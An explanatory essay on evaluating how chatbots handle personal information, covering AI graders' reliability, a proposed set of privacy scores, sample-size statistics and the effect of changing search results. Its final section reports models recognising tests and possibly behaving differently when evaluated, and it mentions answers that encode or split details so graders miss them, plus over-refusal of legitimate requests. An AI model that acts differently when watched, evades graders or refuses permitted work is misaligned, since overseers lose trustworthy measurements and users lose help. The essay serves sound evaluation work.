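Evaluators often use AI models as graders because a large test produces far more answers than people can read. Nakka and colleagues examined how reliable these graders are on privacy. They collected 125,000 answers from five models and graded them with guard models, which are trained to flag unsafe text, and judge models, which are general-purpose models given grading instructions. The graders disagreed widely about the same answers.

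Some graders had misread the answer. A model may encode a detail or split it into pieces, and a grader that can't decode the text will miss it. Others understood the answer but defined disclosure differently. Some counted only a stated detail, while others also counted advice on where to find one. Sherman's trial raises the same issue, since Gemini refused to give an address and then named the websites that sell them. Better reading won't settle whether that is a failure, so the evaluator has to decide beforehand. It is best to count such advice separately from disclosures.

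PrivacyEvalClaw, the grader that Nakka and colleagues built, is an AI agent that gathers evidence before reaching a verdict. Its 33 tools include other graders, decoders and programs that detect personal details. It makes an initial judgment, then asks specific questions about anything doubtful. When its tools disagree, it looks into the disagreement instead of going with the majority. The researchers compared its verdicts with human labels on 350 answers, 218 of which people had marked as disclosures.

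| Grader | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of 12 guard models | 50.69% |
| Best single guard model | 69.21% |
| Majority vote of five judge models | 70.36% |
| Best single judge model | 80.34% |
| PrivacyEvalClaw, smaller model | 81.07% |
| PrivacyEvalClaw, larger model | 85.43% |

A grader that labeled every answer a disclosure would have agreed with the human labels 62.3% of the time (218 out of 350), more often than the majority vote of the guard models did. Guard models screen for harmful content in general, and a polite sentence containing a phone number doesn't look harmful, so most of them make the same error and a majority vote can't correct it.

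PrivacyEvalClaw does modestly better than the best single judge, by two or three answers in 350 with the smaller model and about 18 with the larger one. Some of the gain with the larger model probably comes from the model itself, not from the tools. When Nakka and colleagues asked another model to compare grading sessions, it overwhelmingly preferred PrivacyEvalClaw's process to that of a grader without tools. But on the quality of the outcome alone, versions without the guard models or without the tool for analysing disagreements beat the full system more often than they lost to it. The extra tools clearly give a human reviewer more to inspect, but they may not all improve the verdict.

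Even 85% agreement can produce a misleading score when disclosures are rare. Suppose a chatbot discloses something in 20 of 1,000 answers, and the grader is right 85% of the time about both good and bad answers. It will catch 17 of the 20 disclosures and wrongly flag 147 of the other 980 answers. The evaluator would report a disclosure rate of 16.4% when the true rate is 2%. Evaluators can correct for this by having people read all 164 flagged answers, plus a random sample of the rest to estimate how many disclosures the grader missed.

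Human labels and grading rubrics can be wrong too. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi notes "some noticeable slippage" in Anthropic's newer safeguards scores but suspects that the model is often right and the rubric wrong. That is plausible for borderline cases such as a piano tuner's home address, but much less so for Joren Corrant's mobile number. If evaluators published graded sample answers about invented people, readers could judge for themselves.

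Das and colleagues' auditor made almost no mistakes because it was given the secret. Nakka and colleagues' graders had to judge from the request and the answer whether the answer revealed private information, and nothing in an answer shows whether a phone number is real. The two tests differ in many other ways, but a reliable list of correct details is probably more useful for designing a doxxing test than a more capable grader.

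### A set of scores

No single number can describe how a chatbot handles personal information. A useful report would give at least six.

- **Requested details disclosed:** the share of requests for a protected detail in which the answer gives it, even after a refusal.
- **Volunteered details per answer:** the average number of personal details that nobody asked for. A relative's address and phone number count as two. A clinic's opening hours don't count, because they aren't personal.
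- **Third parties exposed:** the number of relatives, namesakes and other third parties whose private details appear.
- **Refused in every wording:** the share of protected items that the model withholds however the evaluator words the request.
- **Over-refusals:** the share of allowed requests that the model declines.
- **Status of each detail:** whether it is current, outdated or about someone else.

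Suppose an evaluator asks two chatbots for the home addresses of 100 private people, using five wordings for each person. The evaluator also sends 100 allowed requests, such as one for the phone number of the clinic where Nora works. The results below are invented.

| Score | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Requested addresses disclosed | 20 of 500 | 20 of 500 |
| People protected in every wording | 96 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
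| Volunteered details per allowed request | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Third parties exposed | 3 | 45 |
| Over-refusals | 9 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Disclosed addresses: current, outdated, someone else's | 15, 3, 2 | 8, 7, 5 |

Both chatbots withheld the address in 96% of the 500 answers, but that rate alone is not enough to compare their safety. Chatbot A gave out the addresses of the same four people every time, whereas Chatbot B gave out 20 people's addresses once each. B also exposed 45 third parties, mostly while answering harmless questions. A is safer for the people asked about and their relatives, but it refused legitimate requests from nine users. A developer might reasonably try to fix A's over-refusals, but should not release B.

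Allowed requests, such as those for a business's number or a colleague's job title, let evaluators check both whether the model refuses too often and, when it answers, what it adds beyond the information requested.

Evaluators also need a rule for partial details. In its new test of influence operations, Anthropic counts partial help towards a harmful result as harmful, even if the model stops before finishing the task. Under the same rule, a street name without a house number would be a disclosure. That is sensible for a short street like Tansy Lane but harsh for a road with 2,000 homes. Evaluators could avoid this problem by recording partial addresses in a separate column.

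The status of a detail is the hardest score to collect. Volunteers can say whether an address is theirs and whether it is current. If it belongs to someone else, they may not know whose it is, and calling an unknown number to find out would disturb someone the test is meant to protect. An evaluator can mark such details as unverified and still count them, because leaving out wrong answers would give a better score to a chatbot that exposes the wrong people.

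### What a small sample allows

A test uses a few people to estimate what would happen to many others, so its result carries a margin of error. If x of n requests lead to a disclosure, the observed rate is p = x/n. A standard way to find the range of true rates compatible with that result, called the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Over many repeated tests, about 95% of the intervals calculated in this way would contain the true rate. Harrison Dupré's ten current addresses from 33 names give a range from roughly 17% to 47%. That is enough to establish that Grok had a serious problem in December 2025. It isn't enough to tell whether a later version that disclosed seven addresses in 33 had improved.

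A chatbot that discloses nothing in a test may still disclose private information later. If its true disclosure rate is p, the chance of seeing no disclosures in 200 independent requests is (1 − p)^200. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1.5%, so a chatbot with that disclosure rate would still pass the test about one time in 20. Evaluators can therefore treat 1.5% as the 95% upper confidence limit after a perfect result, and dividing 3 by the number of requests approximates this limit. At a 1.5% disclosure rate, a chatbot that received 100,000 requests for private addresses would give out about 1,500. To lower the limit to 0.1%, an evaluator would need about 3,000 requests without a disclosure.

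The same arithmetic applies to developers' own figures. OpenAI's launched deep research model failed about four of 200 synthetic privacy examples, so its true failure rate on similar examples could be anywhere from about 0.8% to 5%.

Rewording the questions is an easy way to enlarge a test, but it adds less information than the number of requests suggests. Suppose an evaluator asks about ten volunteers in 20 wordings each. That makes 200 requests, but the answers about the same person tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the usual correction divides 200 by 1 + 19 × 0.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 19 independent requests. With no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is then about 15% instead of 1.5%. Adding people would help much more than adding wordings, but volunteers are scarce.

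Comparing two versions of a model takes even larger samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in disclosures from 4% to 2%, an evaluator needs about 1,100 independent requests for each version. Tests built from long conversations are rarely that large. Anthropic's new test set on influence operations has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, 160 in total. Even if every conversation were independent, a tracking and surveillance test of that size would have a margin of error of about five points either way around a score of 90%, so a drop of two or three points between models could easily be chance.

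These calculations also assume that the subjects are a random sample of the people the evaluator cares about, but volunteers are not a random sample. Recruiting more volunteers of the same sort narrows the interval without correcting this bias. Evaluators can at least recruit people who differ in the ways most likely to matter, such as having a common or a rare name, renting or owning a home, and living in a country with or without people-search sites.

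### Search results that change

When a chatbot can search the web, the same question can get different answers on different days even if the model hasn't changed. A data broker may remove a record, a search engine may reorder its results, or a website may block automated visitors. Evaluators should therefore save the pages the search tool returns each time and measure separately how often the search found the detail and how often the model disclosed it once found.

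Suppose a search tool finds the correct addresses of 40 out of 200 people, and the model discloses ten of them. The overall disclosure rate is 5%, but the model disclosed a quarter of the addresses the tool found. If a better search tool later finds 120 addresses and the model still discloses a quarter, it will expose 30 people, and the overall rate will rise to 15%. Someone who looked only at the overall rate would conclude that the model had become more likely to disclose addresses it has, and might spend months retraining it even though the better search tool caused the increase.

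Saved pages also allow a fairer comparison between models, since the evaluator can show each model the same material. But the pages become outdated and won't include a new broker site that the live tool has begun to find. A good test would use saved pages to compare models and live searches to estimate what users currently receive. Unless the evaluator invented the details, the saved pages contain real people's information, so they need the same protection as the answer key.

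### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it suspects that someone is testing it. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned this suspicion much more often than earlier models, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. In June the company reported only modest effects on behaviour. In November it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that these two models voiced the suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

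Doxxing tests could be especially easy for a model to recognise. Ilse Corrant, an invented accountant, has a husband, a brother and a job but no trace on the web, so a model that searches for her may conclude that she doesn't exist. It might then refuse more readily because it expects to be graded, which would make it look safer than it is. It might instead give out her address because it reasonably concludes that nobody will be harmed, and the test would then understate its safety. Evaluators can't assume that these two effects cancel out.

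Evaluators can make tests more realistic by creating web pages about the subject or by using volunteers, who already have real online traces. They can also word requests as users do. Perhaps one in a hundred real messages to a chatbot asks where somebody lives, whereas every message in a test may do so. To check whether this difference affects the results, an evaluator can mix a few test requests into long, ordinary conversations and compare the disclosure rates.

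Developers could look for doxxing in real conversations by counting the home addresses and private phone numbers in chatbot answers. For its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic similarly sampled real traffic, had a model grade it, and combined the results using a method that it says preserves users' privacy. Developers would have no list of correct details, so they couldn't tell a real address from an invented one. Only developers are in a position to run such a test, and they would have to process personal information about people who have never used the chatbot and haven't agreed to this.
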